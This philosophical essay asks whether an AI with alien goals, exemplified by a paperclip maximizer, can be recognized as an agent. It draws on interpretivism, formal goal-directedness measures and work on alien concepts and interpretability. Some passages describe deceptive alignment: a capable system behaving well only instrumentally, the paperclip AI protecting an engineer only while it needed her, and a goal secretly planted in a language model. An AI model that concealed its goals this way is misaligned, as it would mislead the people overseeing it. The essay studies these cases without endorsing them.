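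A harder case is a machine built to clean floors that now pursues paperclips because of a fault in its training. An interpreter who follows the rule will first assume that it wants clean floors. She predicts that it will go to the dusty corner, but it goes to the wire store. After enough failures like this, she needs a special explanation for the machine's goal. The fault in training provides one, but it doesn't make paperclips more appealing to her.

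Value charity is therefore best understood as advice about where to start. On Dennett's account, an attribution is correct if it belongs to the most predictive interpretation, even if that interpretation violates value charity. As a first guess, value charity may be good for people and poor for machines, but evidence can override it in either case.

### Comparing agents with devices

How much evidence it takes to detect a goal depends on what else could explain the behaviour. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) gives a formal version of the intentional stance that compares two kinds of explanation for what a system does. One treats the system as a device, which responds to its inputs by a fixed or learned rule, such as "if there is a wall in front, turn right". The other treats it as an agent, which chooses whatever best serves a goal, apart from occasional mistakes.

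The observer gives each kind of explanation a prior probability of one half. Within the agent half, she divides the probability among possible goals, so that each goal $u$ has a weight $w_u$ and the weights add up to 1. She then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is on each hypothesis. If $M_g$ is the weighted average of this probability over all the goals and $M_d$ is the corresponding average over all the devices, Bayes' rule gives

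$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}.$$

Orseau and colleagues tried this on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four balloons, where the possible goals were to reach the red, green, blue or magenta balloon. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured the agent hypothesis by about 900 to 1. They also strongly favoured it when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, though it could have got there in 36, because even an inefficient path to somewhere so hard to reach is unlikely to be an accident. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to 1. After 100 random steps, neither hypothesis explained much, and the device hypothesis had a probability of 0.92.

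In another test, the triangle headed for the magenta balloon and then changed course for the green one. If the observer assumed that an agent never changes its goal, the device hypothesis explained this path better. If she allowed for occasional changes of goal, the agent hypothesis explained it much better. Whether she recognizes an agent can therefore depend on which goals and changes of goal she is prepared to consider, but it doesn't depend on whether she wants the magenta balloon herself.

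### How many moves it takes

A simplified case makes it possible to work out how much an unfamiliar goal slows the interpreter down. Suppose a machine repeatedly chooses among four moves. If it is a device, it picks each with probability 0.25. If it is an agent with a certain goal, it takes the move that best serves that goal with probability 0.9 and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Whenever the machine makes the efficient move, the agent hypothesis gains a factor of

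$$\frac{0.9}{0.25} = 3.6,$$

which is $\log_2 3.6 \approx 1.85$ bits of evidence. A mistake costs more than an efficient move gains. Each of the other three moves has a probability of about 0.033 if the machine is an agent, so seeing one reduces the odds by a factor of 7.5, or about 2.9 bits.

The agent and device hypotheses start with equal priors, but the agent's half is divided among many goals. Suppose a familiar goal, such as getting food, has a weight of $2^{-5}$, or 1 in 32, and an alien goal has a weight of $2^{-20}$, or about one in a million. If the machine makes only efficient moves, the odds of each goal against the device hypothesis are as follows.

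| Goal | Weight | Odds after 3 moves | Odds after 11 moves | Overtakes the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | $2^{-5}$ | 1.46 | about 41,000 | After 3 moves |
| Alien | $2^{-20}$ | 0.00004 | 1.26 | After 11 moves |
| Excluded in advance | 0 | 0 | 0 | Never |

The alien goal starts out 32,768 times less probable than the familiar one, but the interpreter needs to see only eight more moves to detect it. Each efficient move multiplies the odds in favor of the goal, so the evidence soon outweighs even a very low prior.

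If an interpreter gave the goal a prior probability of zero, its probability would still be zero after a thousand efficient moves, even though the factor in favour of the agent hypothesis would by then be a number with 557 digits. The interpreter would have to keep treating the machine as a device, or attribute some familiar goal to it and assume it had made a long series of mistakes.

In these terms, value charity as a first guess gives familiar goals higher priors, while the shared-value premise gives a prior of zero to any set of goals too unlike the interpreter's own. A defender of the premise can reply that zero is the right prior, because an agent with only alien goals is a contradiction. The calculation can't refute this, but it shows that the premise requires an interpreter to reject the hypothesis that a system has such goals, however well that hypothesis predicts the system's behavior.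 If having a goal consists in being well predicted by it, as Dennett thinks, the interpreter has no reason to reject a hypothesis that predicts well.

An alien goal needn't have a low prior, either. Orseau and colleagues suggest that a goal's weight could depend on the length of its description in some programming language, with each extra bit halving the weight. "As many paperclips as possible" is a short description, at least in a language that has a word for paperclips. A full description of what an ordinary person wants would probably be much longer. Under this kind of prior, the paperclip AI could be easier to recognize as an agent than a person is.

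### Devices that learn

The device in this example never learns anything, which makes the agent hypothesis look better than it should. The devices that Orseau and colleagues use in their experiments do learn. In each situation, they start by giving all the moves the same probability and then shift toward the moves they have already seen there. With four moves, a device that has seen the same move $k$ times in a situation, and no other, gives it a probability of

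$$\frac{k+1}{k+4}$$

the next time. This is 0.25 at first, then 0.4, then 0.5.

Suppose the machine faces the same situation repeatedly and always makes the efficient move. The agent hypothesis now takes 5 moves instead of 3 to overtake the device hypothesis if the goal is familiar, and never overtakes it if the goal is alien. After 26 repetitions, both hypotheses assign the next move a probability of 0.9. By then the agent hypothesis has gained a factor of only about 236, or less than 8 bits, and the alien goal needs 20.

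Orseau and colleagues let the observer learn how often the agent makes mistakes, which makes the comparison fairer to the agent hypothesis. The alien-goal hypothesis then does become more probable than the device hypothesis, but only after 2,506 repetitions. If every move takes place in a new situation, 12 moves are enough. An interpreter who wants to know whether a machine has a strange goal should therefore put an obstacle in its way or move the steel somewhere else, because she will learn very little from watching it do the same thing for another week.

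Even new situations can't distinguish an agent from every possible device. If the device hypotheses include every possible program, one of them plans how to make paperclips and predicts the same behaviour as the agent hypothesis in every situation. The agent hypothesis can then lead only by a fixed amount, which reflects the extra length needed to describe the planning procedure as part of the device. Orseau and colleagues discuss giving slow programs lower priors as one remedy. Still, an observer who settles on a "device" that plans how to make paperclips in every situation has discovered what its plans aim at.

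### Scores for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn the intentional stance into a score that doesn't use priors over goals. The score measures how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by supposing it is pursuing a particular goal than by guessing at random. To avoid assuming that only competent systems have goals, they find the most random behaviour that would achieve each possible level of success on average. They then use whichever of these best predicts the system's actual behaviour.

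Their simplest example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes toward the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8, and the score, in natural logarithms, is

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 - \ln 0.5 \approx -0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19.$$

The score is the average evidence per choice. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69 nats (1 bit), the maximum for a choice between two moves, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. The agent with four moves, which makes the efficient one nine times in ten, would score about 1.37 bits. This is less than the 1.85 bits from an efficient move because the average includes the agent's mistakes.

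An observer who doesn't know the goal can search through a class of possible goals and take the highest score. The mouse can effectively only prefer getting the cheese, prefer not getting it, or be indifferent. The search treats the first two alike, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese also gets 0.69, although MacDermott and colleagues point out that a minus sign could mark the difference.

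The researchers tested the search on a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal area without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it off course. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for the goal they had set fell, because reaching a larger area is weaker evidence of trying to reach it. The highest score over all possible goals stayed high because the agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, as if its goal were to reach only those. The method had found a goal that predicted the behaviour very well but was narrower than the one used to produce it.

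The method also has trouble distinguishing final goals from instrumental ones. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect one thing only by affecting another, it will look at least as goal-directed toward the second as toward the first. For instance, if the paperclip AI can affect the number of paperclips only through the supply of steel, it will score at least as high for steel as for paperclips. An interpreter can tell which one the AI wants for its own sake only by finding a situation where the two goals would require different actions.

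A low score doesn't show that a system has no goals, since the observer may not have tested for the goal it has. A high score can also be uninformative, because any system whose behaviour is fully predictable gets the maximum score for the goal of doing exactly what it does. The same absurd goal makes behaviour alone insufficient to reveal what people want. MacDermott and colleagues exclude that goal by not allowing goals to be about the system's own actions.

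A later measure separates a system's effort from its ability. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score is

$$\frac{\text{actual performance} - \text{random performance}}{\text{performance with full use of capabilities} - \text{random performance}}.$$

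In one task designed by Everitt and colleagues, a language model has to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it can measure the blocks as often as it likes with an unreliable ruler. Suppose two blocks chosen at random make a tower of 15 cm on average, the model would average 17 cm if it measured as carefully as it can, and it actually averages 16.5 cm. The model gains 1.5 cm over random choice out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 1.5 / 2 = 0.75. A model that is bad at measuring but does its best would score 1. Most of the models the researchers tested in spring 2025 scored below 1, often because they took fewer measurements when measuring was only the first step of a larger task. Encouraging them in the prompt helped only a little.

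The measure helps show how hard a system tries to reach a goal, but the experimenter supplies that goal, so the measure can't reveal one that nobody suspected. If the paperclip AI put as little effort as possible into the tower because it was thinking about wire for paperclips, it would just look unmotivated.

### Whether the measures are objective

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that no such measure can be objective, partly because goals can be described at different levels of detail. A mouse that runs toward a piece of cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, some ingredient of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it runs, so that no path is evidence that the mouse wants to end up there. Adding a second mouse creates further difficulties.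 If one mouse walks away from the cheese, the other has to work out whether the first is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell.

An interpreter can solve some of these problems in practice, for example by offering the mouse cream cheese, or feeding it first, and seeing what changes. The black hole case is harder, but it resembles the desires about unreachable regions that no behaviour could reveal in anyone, including people with ordinary values.

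*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also doubts that agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle, because a system can usually be interpreted as an agent in many different ways. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024), part of the same programme, studies when a system behaves *as if* it were an agent, and includes thermostats whether or not they are really agents. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) gives a related test. Given a physical system and a decision problem with hidden facts, the test checks whether the system's internal states can serve as beliefs about those facts, and whether the system acts optimally given those beliefs and a goal.

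An observer has to choose which variables to measure, how finely to describe the goals and which devices to compare them with, and different choices can lead to different answers. A formula is therefore unlikely to find the one true goal of every system. This doesn't support the shared-value premise, though, because the observer could make any of these choices without asking whether the resulting goal appeals to her.

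Deliberate concealment is a more practical difficulty. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems become more capable, because a system with other goals may behave well as a means to them. The paperclip AI protected the engineer in this way while it needed her. An observer might then very confidently attribute a familiar goal and be wrong. Value charity would make the mistake worse by giving the observer another reason to accept the friendly interpretation.

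### A machine on another planet

In 2008, Yudkowsky described a case in which explorers land on another planet and find a large metal object with superconducting wires and hundreds of closely fitting gears. They have no idea what it is for, but it seems they could still tell that something had designed it. A later discussion thread, *[SEQ RERUN] Recognizing Intelligence*, summarizes and debates the case.

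The explorers can do this because gears move mechanical force from one place to another, which is useful for many different purposes. Most randomly shaped pieces of metal would jam or fly apart. Hard metal is also useful for almost any purpose that stays the same for long, since it keeps its shape. So the explorers assume only that the makers' goals had some regularity. If the makers had wanted something completely different at every moment, they would have been as likely to produce a heap of dust as a machine.

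The agent-or-device comparison gives the same result. Suppose 32,768 alien goals, each with a weight of $2^{-20}$, all call for the same first few moves, such as collecting metal and storing energy. Their combined weight is $2^{-5}$, the same as that of the familiar goal in the earlier example. After three efficient moves, an observer should therefore think the machine is more likely to have one of these goals than to be a device, although each goal is still very improbable. She can recognize that the machine is pursuing a goal well before she knows which goal it is.

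The obvious objection is that this resembles the old argument that living things are so intricate that God must have designed them. Natural selection produces intricate and useful structures without any intelligence. One participant in the discussion suggests that alien "bees" might build the gears by instinct, as bees on Earth build hives. The explorers also rely on their knowledge of what unintelligent processes usually produce, which could mislead them on an unfamiliar planet. They could also be wrong about the machine's function, since it might be a bomb that is supposed to fly apart.

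These objections show that the explorers have found evidence of an optimization process, which is anything that reliably steers the world toward a narrow range of outcomes, whether or not it has beliefs and desires. The explorers would need to know how the makers coped with new situations to find out whether they were agents. The same participant expects machines built by instinct to be much alike. If the explorers found that the makers had switched metals when the first ran out and redesigned the gears to suit the new one, the bee hypothesis would look much weaker. Neither hypothesis requires the explorers to share the makers' values, which they don't know.

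### How people recognize goals

Psychologists use a similar comparison to test whether infants attribute goals. In the usual design, a baby watches a simple shape repeatedly go around an obstacle to reach a target until she starts to lose interest. The experimenter then removes the obstacle and shows her the shape either going straight to the target or making its old detour. A baby who has only learned the shape's path should find the straight line more surprising, because she hasn't seen it before. A baby who takes the shape to be heading for the target should expect it to go straight there, and should look longer at the detour. As with devices that learn, telling a goal from a habit requires a new situation. The baby can expect the straight path without wanting the target herself.

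Adults may be less neutral when they judge someone who does harm. Even if they saw less agency in people with worse values, this could be a bias rather than evidence for the shared-value premise. A burglar who spends six months studying a building's alarms is no worse a planner than a locksmith who spends six months learning to install them. If people tend to underrate the planning of those whose values they reject, they may also underrate a machine with alien goals, which is a reason to rely on its record of predicted behaviour instead of their first impression.

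### Representing a goal

In one version of chess, each player tries to lose all his pieces. A spectator who has never heard of it will think at first that both players are terrible. After they have given away a queen and two rooks, and have each turned down several chances to save a piece, she may start to wonder whether they want to lose them. Once she considers this goal, which she had previously ignored, she can predict many of their moves by working out which ones would serve it. She can do this without sharing the goal, and she may think the game is pointless.

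An interpreter of the paperclip AI has to do the same. She must have the concept of a paperclip, know enough about wire and presses to tell which actions lead to more paperclips, and give the goal some probability before she starts. Davidson is right that she and the machine must have many of the same objects in view. Her own values may also suggest which goals to consider first. But how strongly the evidence supports each goal depends on how well that goal predicts what the machine does, not on whether she finds it worth pursuing. The method fails only for goals she can't represent, which in effect have a prior of zero.

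## Whose interpretation counts, and what it may draw on

If the paperclip AI had a twin with the same final goal, the twin could apply value charity in full and still conclude that the AI wants only paperclips, and the AI could interpret the twin the same way. So the argument against the paperclip AI depends on who the interpreter is, and perhaps also on which concepts she has and what evidence she can use.

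### Four kinds of interpreter

The interpreter could be an actual human. In a 1992 paper, Davidson comes close to requiring this, arguing that nobody could meet all the conditions for being interpretable "without actually being interpreted". He thinks that a lone creature's responses can't show whether it is thinking about a distant table or something on its own skin. A second creature settles this by responding to the table too. Byrne finds the conclusion extraordinary. It seems to imply that if nobody ever heard him say "chair", there would be no answer to what he meant by the word. Replying that an interpreter would have understood him had she been there replaces the actual interpreter with a possible one. The requirement also has little to do with values, since an AI that had always worked alone on an asteroid would have no goals by this standard, even if it had been working for human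 happiness.

Byrne distinguishes two versions of the Ideal Interpreter, who is an idealized human. Dennett's version, whom Byrne calls the Homely Interpreter, watches people and uses everyday methods to work out what they think, but she never misapplies those methods or loses concentration. Davidson's Radical Interpreter works more like a scientist and could in principle do all her work from written data in a laboratory.

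Neither kind of idealization changes the interpreter's values, so either idealized interpreter would still see no point in paperclips. One could idealize her values too, but then an agent would have to share the *correct* values rather than human ones. This requirement assumes that correct values exist, and it could exclude a human society with terrible values just as it excludes the AI.

The interpreter could also be any possible interpreter, which could mean at least one or all of them. If one is enough, any coherent set of final goals passes, because we can always imagine a twin who shares it. If all of them have to succeed, nobody passes. The engineer at the paperclip factory, for example, would fail because the AI is a possible interpreter and shares none of her final goals.

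Finally, the interpreter could be another system of the same kind, such as the twin. If the shared-value premise is true and concerns final goals, the choice of interpreter gives these results:

| Interpreter | Is the paperclip AI an agent with its own goals? | Is the engineer? |
|---|---|---|
| An actual human | No | Yes |
| An idealized human | No | Yes |
| Some possible interpreter | Yes | Yes |
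| Every possible interpreter | No | No |
| The AI's twin | Yes | No |

A defender of the argument could object that the twin can't interpret anything unless it already has beliefs and values, and the argument denies that it has any. But according to interpretivism, a human interpreter's own values also consist in how someone would interpret her. If humans can still serve as each other's interpreters, it isn't clear why two machines can't. We start with human interpreters because we are human, but this doesn't show that an agent has to be interpretable by a human.

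### Whether agency depends on the audience

Perhaps the paperclip AI is an agent for its twin but not for us. Dennett describes, but doesn't accept, a similar view that asking whether someone has a belief is like asking whether he has style or would make a good wife. This relativism wouldn't help the argument much, because if "agent" always means "agent for a certain audience", the orthogonality thesis requires only that the paperclip AI be an agent for some audience, and the twin is one.

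Byrne shows how an interpretivist can avoid relativism. He compares interpretivism to a view of morality on which anyone who disagrees with an idealized impartial observer is mistaken, even someone from a very different society. If this view also defines the observer by reference to human beings as they actually are, the moral facts would have been the same even if our moral judgements had been different. An interpretivist can similarly define an agent's goals as those that an idealized version of actual humans would attribute to it, which makes the twin's interpretation of the AI false.

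This is consistent, but it makes the conclusion less interesting. The two machines could define "agent" in terms of idealized paperclip AIs and conclude that the engineer isn't one. They wouldn't be contradicting us, because they would mean something else by the word. Similarly, if we define a day as one rotation of the Earth, there are no days on Mars, but the sun still rises there. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers discusses the similar worry that what it is to believe something might depend on details of human psychology. He doubts that the word "belief" is so narrow, but says that if it is, we can define a broader notion that applies to AI systems too.

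Byrne also mentions a "problem of anthropocentrism". If the Ideal Interpreter is human, there can't be believers whose language no human could interpret. Davidson argued for this consequence in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974).

The argument against the paperclip AI needs only one half of interpretivism, the claim that someone has a belief *only if* the Ideal Interpreter would attribute it. Most of Byrne's objections to interpretivism concern this half. He imagines a believer whose beliefs, by a law of nature, produce rays that confuse any interpreter nearby. Another believer has such sharp senses that he would notice anyone trying to interpret him, and he correctly believes that nobody is. No interpreter who was present could discover this belief, because he would notice her and stop believing it. These cases are a bigger problem for Dennett's version of the view than for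 Davidson's, because Davidson's interpreter doesn't have to be present.

Byrne considers a weaker view, on which the Ideal Interpreter's attributing a belief to someone is enough for them to have it but isn't required. He doubts this view too. But if an interpretivist adopted it and extended it to desires, the argument would lose its first premise, because a human interpreter's failure to find an alien goal would not show that the goal wasn't there.

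The most plausible option for an interpretivist is probably to require only that *some* possible interpreter could make sense of the AI as an agent. Whether it is an agent then doesn't depend on who is interpreting it, and humans can still check whether an attribution is correct. The twin could tell the engineer, "It wants as many paperclips as possible," and she could test this by seeing whether the AI goes to the wire store. She would be relying on the twin's interpretation without sharing the twin's values.

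### Theories of content made for humans

The engineer can use the twin's explanation because she already knows what a paperclip is. A machine might want something humans have no concept of, and it isn't obvious what would make its internal states about that thing. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) discuss what makes an AI's states mean anything. They imagine a neural network called SmartCredit that gives a woman named Lucie a score of 550, so her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes this number a measure of her creditworthiness.

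Cappelen and Dever argue that nobody can find out what an AI system's outputs mean by examining only its network's calculations, just as nobody can find out what makes a dollar bill valuable by examining its threads. The bill's value depends on how people use it, and meaning likewise depends partly on things outside the system. This view is called externalism about content.

But the existing externalist theories are about humans. On Saul Kripke's theory of names, parents name a baby, other people pick up the name from them, and each speaker intends to use it for the same person as the speaker before. SmartCredit has never named anything and has no such intentions. Cappelen and Dever therefore remove the features of these theories that are specific to humans, while trying to keep enough detail for the theories to be useful. They suggest that training connected SmartCredit's output to the property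 of being high risk, as naming connects a name to a person. The programmers gave it old cases that they had labelled "high risk" or "low risk", and the network changed its settings according to how well its answers matched the labels.

The proposal leaves some choices open. Suppose a programmer mistakenly labels three people, A, B and C, as high risk. SmartCredit may then have learned to detect people who are high risk, or people who are either high risk or one of A, B and C. The interpreter of the machine with the levers faced the same difficulty in choosing between "paperclips" and "paperclips until 2040".

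Cappelen and Dever adapt a version of charity from Timothy Williamson to guide such choices. Williamson imagines Alex, who thinks he can read people's characters in their faces. Alex sees Bea and decides that she is, say, kind, brave and musical. She is none of these, but Ceres, a stranger in New Zealand, is all three. An interpreter who tried to make as many of Alex's beliefs true as possible would have to say, absurdly, that he is talking about Ceres. Williamson's interpreter instead maximizes what Alex *knows*. She takes him to be talking about Bea, because then he at least knows that Bea is in front of him, whereas his three beliefs about Ceres would be true only by luck and so would not be knowledge.

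Cappelen and Dever instead recommend the theory of content that maximizes what *we*, the interpreters, end up knowing, because a central purpose of attributing content to AI systems is to learn from them. This doesn't require the AI to share our values, and it can count against attributing familiar goals. If the engineer reads the paperclip AI's production plan as a plan to satisfy customers, she will wrongly expect production to stop when the orders are filled, whereas reading it as a plan to make as many paperclips as possible will tell her that the steel is going into more paperclips.

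But the audience matters again, because different interpreters want to know different things. Cappelen and Dever accept that AI systems with interests of their own might interpret each other, or us, by principles that maximize the systems' knowledge or even their power. Human interpreters could differ too. If SmartCredit's scores happened to predict heart disease very well, a doctor might learn more by reading 550 as a health score. Cappelen and Dever apply their principle to the choice of a theory of content, not to each output separately, so they don't have to say that the score means one thing to the bank and another to the doctor. But they still need a way to decide whose interests count when choosing the theory.

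They also describe a program whose aims gradually move beyond its programmer's understanding. At first, a bank's loan program looks for applicants who are likely to default. The programmer then trains it to avoid the most costly defaults, and later gives it feedback only on the bank's overall finances. He no longer knows what it looks for in an application. Saying that it looks for loans that will improve the bank's finances gives its purpose, but not the feature of the applications it uses to choose. If a human adviser explained his choices this way, we would feel that he was hiding his method. Similarly, we may know that the paperclip AI wants paperclips but have no word for the property by which it chooses its steel.

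### Goals that require a new concept

Cappelen and Dever, in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, consider what would happen if an AI had concepts that humans lack. In their example, people in a community are dying younger, and nobody knows why. An AI searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and other data, and finds a crucial factor. It points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent area of high pressure. No human word or combination of human words picks out what these have in common. Cappelen and Dever call content that humans can't express in this way alien content. We can call the factor gloob, a word they made up for such cases.

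Alien content is different from an alien goal. The paperclip AI has an alien goal but can state it with a familiar concept, paperclips. A machine that wanted to reduce gloob so that people would live longer would have a familiar goal but use an alien concept in pursuing it. A machine that wanted as much gloob as possible for its own sake would have both an alien goal and alien content.

A follower of Davidson might object that radical interpretation can always produce a translation. Cappelen and Dever make two replies. First, we might recognize a creature's activity as intelligent and see that it sorts things into categories, but find that none of our categories sorts them the same way. Second, an AI may have no beliefs or desires to interpret. Only the first reply helps someone who thinks there could be agents with alien goals, because it describes an agent that we could recognize but not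 translate, whereas a system without beliefs or desires isn't an agent.

Cappelen and Dever suggest two ways to communicate with such a system. We could find a human concept that overlaps with the alien one or plays a similar role, much as "I am in pain" reports what "ouch" expresses. Or we could adopt the alien concept. We could define "gloobish" as "having whatever feature the AI detects when its red light flashes", but this only labels the feature. To share the concept, our word would have to mean the feature itself. People who learn a word from an expert can come to share the expert's concept by deferring to the expert, but this may not work with a machine.

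The label may be enough for some predictions. If the machine always goes where its red light flashes, the interpreter can predict where it will go next without knowing what gloob is. But she can't predict what it will do in places where nobody has used the detector, and she can't easily tell whether it wants gloob or just wants the light to flash. Her problem is the lack of a concept, and it would be just as serious if the machine were reducing gloob for her benefit.

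There must be limits on what counts as content, or everything would have some. Cappelen and Dever imagine someone who claims his pet rock is saying that it is snowing. When a friend objects that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, he replies that rocks have meaning in their own way, through the positions of their quartz crystals. This is unconvincing because the crystals don't do anything that content does. Cappelen and Dever compare content to a recession. People without banks or jobs could have a recession if they bartered less, but everyone needing a haircut couldn't be a recession, because a recession is a slowdown in economic growth.

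To recognize alien content, we should ask whether it plays the role that content plays for us, for example in explaining what a system does and judging how well it reasons. If the system does nothing like acting or reasoning, Cappelen and Dever suggest asking what these activities are for and looking for something that serves the same purpose. They see no limit in principle to how often we could repeat this step, but accept that we might eventually conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to a very strange AI. None of these tests requires the contents to appeal to us.

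Cappelen and Dever also apply their view to existential risk from AI. Their example is Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, to allow one to come to harm. They argue that we can't give an AI exactly this rule unless it has the concepts of injury and harm. Settling whether its concepts are alien is therefore, they say, "a requirement on even thinking about the alignment issue", the problem of making an AI's goals fit ours. If its concepts are alien, we could look among them for one that depends on facts about human flourishing and plays a suitable role, and use it to state a substitute for the law.

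They are right about what it takes to give an AI a rule in words, but the claim about alignment seems too strong. People train dogs not to bite children without first settling whether dogs have the concept of injury. Sharing concepts also isn't enough for safety, since the paperclip AI can tell that the engineer is in pain but cares only about her output.

### How different an alien concept would be

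Eklund agrees with Cappelen and Dever that there could be alien languages but disagrees about how to study them. Cappelen and Dever separate the question of what gives a word its meaning from the question of why that, rather than something else, does so, and they are happy for such questions to continue forever. Eklund replies in *AI and Alien Languages* that this would make every meaning depend on an endless chain of further facts, which many philosophers consider impossible. He prefers to distinguish a general theory, which covers every possible language and could include knowledge maximization, from specific theories of particular languages.

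Eklund also thinks that Davidson's Swampman shows at least as well as AI does that theories of meaning are too focused on humans. Swampman is an exact physical duplicate of a human that comes into existence by chance. He has no evolutionary history, so he is a problem for any theory on which thoughts get their content from evolution. He is also a more convincing example, because it is easier to doubt that an AI really thinks. Eklund points out that we may talk as if AI systems have contents just because it is convenient.

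His distinction between general and specific theories also applies to the shared-value premise. The premise can exclude every agent with alien goals only if it belongs to a general theory that covers all possible agents. Lewis's platitudes about persons may belong only to a specific theory of human beings.

Eklund separates three kinds of difference that Cappelen and Dever count as alien. A language might have unfamiliar predicates like "grue", which we might find too strange to learn. It might have expressions that are neither names nor predicates but belong to some unknown logical category. Or it might have no sentences with truth conditions, meaning no sentences that are true if the world is one way and false if it is another. Eklund doesn't count unfamiliar predicates as alien, because a language that has them can have exactly the same structure as ours.

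Gloob belongs with grue in this classification. A machine that wanted as much gloob as possible would have a goal with the same form as the paperclip AI's, and we would only be missing a word for it. It is harder to see how a system could have a goal if none of its representations had truth conditions, since we normally think of a goal as something that can be achieved or not. So an interpreter may need to share some of the structure of an agent's thoughts, but this requirement is formal, and the paperclip AI meets it.

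Eklund warns that languages may look more alien than they are. Sentences made of two names, such as "Socrates Plato", seem strange, but if speakers use them to say that Socrates is identical to Plato, only the grammar is new. Conversely, an AI that learned English by general methods, without the innate faculty for language that some linguists attribute to humans, might produce familiar sentences with an unfamiliar underlying structure. Eklund stresses that this is speculation. He believes alien languages are possible mainly because he knows of no good argument against them, not because he has found a clear example.

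### Behaviour, physical facts and computations

Interpreters can also differ in what they know about the agent. Davidson's interpreter knows only the agent's behaviour and surroundings, including which sentences the agent holds true. Lewis's interpreter knows all the physical facts, including those about the agent's brain. Byrne adds that Lewis is asking how the physical facts *determine* what Karl believes, not how anyone could find out, and that this question would have an answer even if nobody could find it.

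A person's actual behaviour may not reveal everything he believes. Byrne imagines someone who notices a rabbit while walking alone in a forest, gives no sign of it, and soon forgets. The walker believed there was a rabbit, since he would have told a rabbit hunter about it if he had met one a moment later. But he met no hunter, so to discover the belief an interpreter would need to know what he would have done in other circumstances, which she can't observe.

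Learning what is inside a system might also change our minds about it, even if it behaves exactly like a person. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke imagined a human body with no brain, controlled by a computer on Mars that looks up what a typical human would do in each situation. Peacocke thinks the body has no beliefs or desires. Byrne finds this debatable.

Chalmers adapts Lewis's problem to AI systems by having the interpreter start from the system's computations and relevant facts about its environment. This makes the problem of the forgotten rabbit much easier, because engineers can rerun a network from the same state with different inputs and see what it would have done. Chalmers's goal is "thought logging", in which a program takes the facts about an AI's computations and lists its beliefs, goals and other attitudes as they occur. While the AI plays chess, for instance, the log might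 record that it has the goal of winning, is 80 per cent confident that a certain queen move will win, and therefore has the goal of making that move. The log can't be complete, since anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endlessly many trivial consequences of it, but it could include the attitudes that matter most.

The methods available in January 2025, when Chalmers reviewed them, were better suited to finding concepts and beliefs than goals. In one experiment, researchers trained classifiers to read the state of the board from the activity of a network that played Othello. When they changed the activity for one square from the pattern for a black piece to the pattern for a white one, the network chose moves that suited a white piece. This is good evidence that the activity represented the board. But the researchers had to know where the pieces were to train the classifiers,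 and there is usually no similar record of a network's goals.

Another method breaks a network's activity into millions of features. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, one of these features responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers amplified it, the model's replies constantly brought up the bridge. But a feature for the bridge isn't a belief about the bridge or a goal of going there. Chalmers points out that the concepts of killing and of humans could both be active whether a system represents "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". The prospects for finding goals may be better than his review suggests, since researchers have uncovered a goal that their colleagues planted in a language model.

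### Goals as internal representations

If researchers can find goals inside a network, perhaps a goal is an internal state that represents an outcome and steers the system toward it. This view contradicts the interpretation premise, because it implies that the paperclip AI wants paperclips if it has the right internal state, whether or not any human, twin or ideal observer could interpret it.

One difficulty is that a system can pursue something without having a separate state that represents it. Dennett's well-known example is a chess program that "thinks it should get its queen out early", although no separate part of the program represents this. A defender of the representational view could deny that the program has this goal, or could say that the whole program represents it. But if the whole program can represent a goal, it is much less clear what researchers should look for.

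A more serious difficulty is saying what makes an internal state represent one thing and not another. Byrne imagines that a light bulb marked "rabbit" lit up in the walker's brain when the walker saw the rabbit. Byrne denies that we could know by reflection alone that an interpreter who saw the bulb could tell what the walker believed. Similarly, a feature doesn't represent paperclips just because researchers call it "paperclip".

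Suppose we open up the machine with two levers and find three stored numbers. There is 0.9 for the left lever, 0.1 for the right lever, and a third number, 1. The machine multiplies each lever's number by 1 and presses the lever with the larger result. We could read 0.9 and 0.1 as the probabilities that the levers release a paperclip, and 1 as the value of getting one. But we could also read them as the probabilities that the levers *don't* release a paperclip, and 1 as the value of not getting one. The calculation is the same on both readings:

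$$0.9 \times 1 = 0.9 > 0.1 \times 1 = 0.1.$$

Even complete knowledge of the calculation therefore leaves us with the same two opposite desires that fitted the machine's behaviour.

The history of the stored numbers does help. If the left lever's number rose whenever that lever released a paperclip, reading it as the probability of a paperclip is much more natural. Chalmers describes two principles that many theories of mental content use. One is that a state represents what it carries information about, which supports this reading. The other is that a state represents what it leads the system to do something about. For desires, this means roughly that a system wants what its actions would bring about if its beliefs were true. Given that the stored probabilities are for paperclips, the machine's choice makes sense only if the third number is the value of getting one.

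Charity returns here to some extent, because to assign contents to the three numbers, we have to take the machine's beliefs to depend on what it has observed and its actions to serve its desires. These conditions are close to Davidson's requirements for beliefs and for coherence. Someone who holds the representational view can say that the conditions are facts about how the machine works rather than an interpreter's assumptions. But on either view, no one has to assume that the machine wants what humans want.

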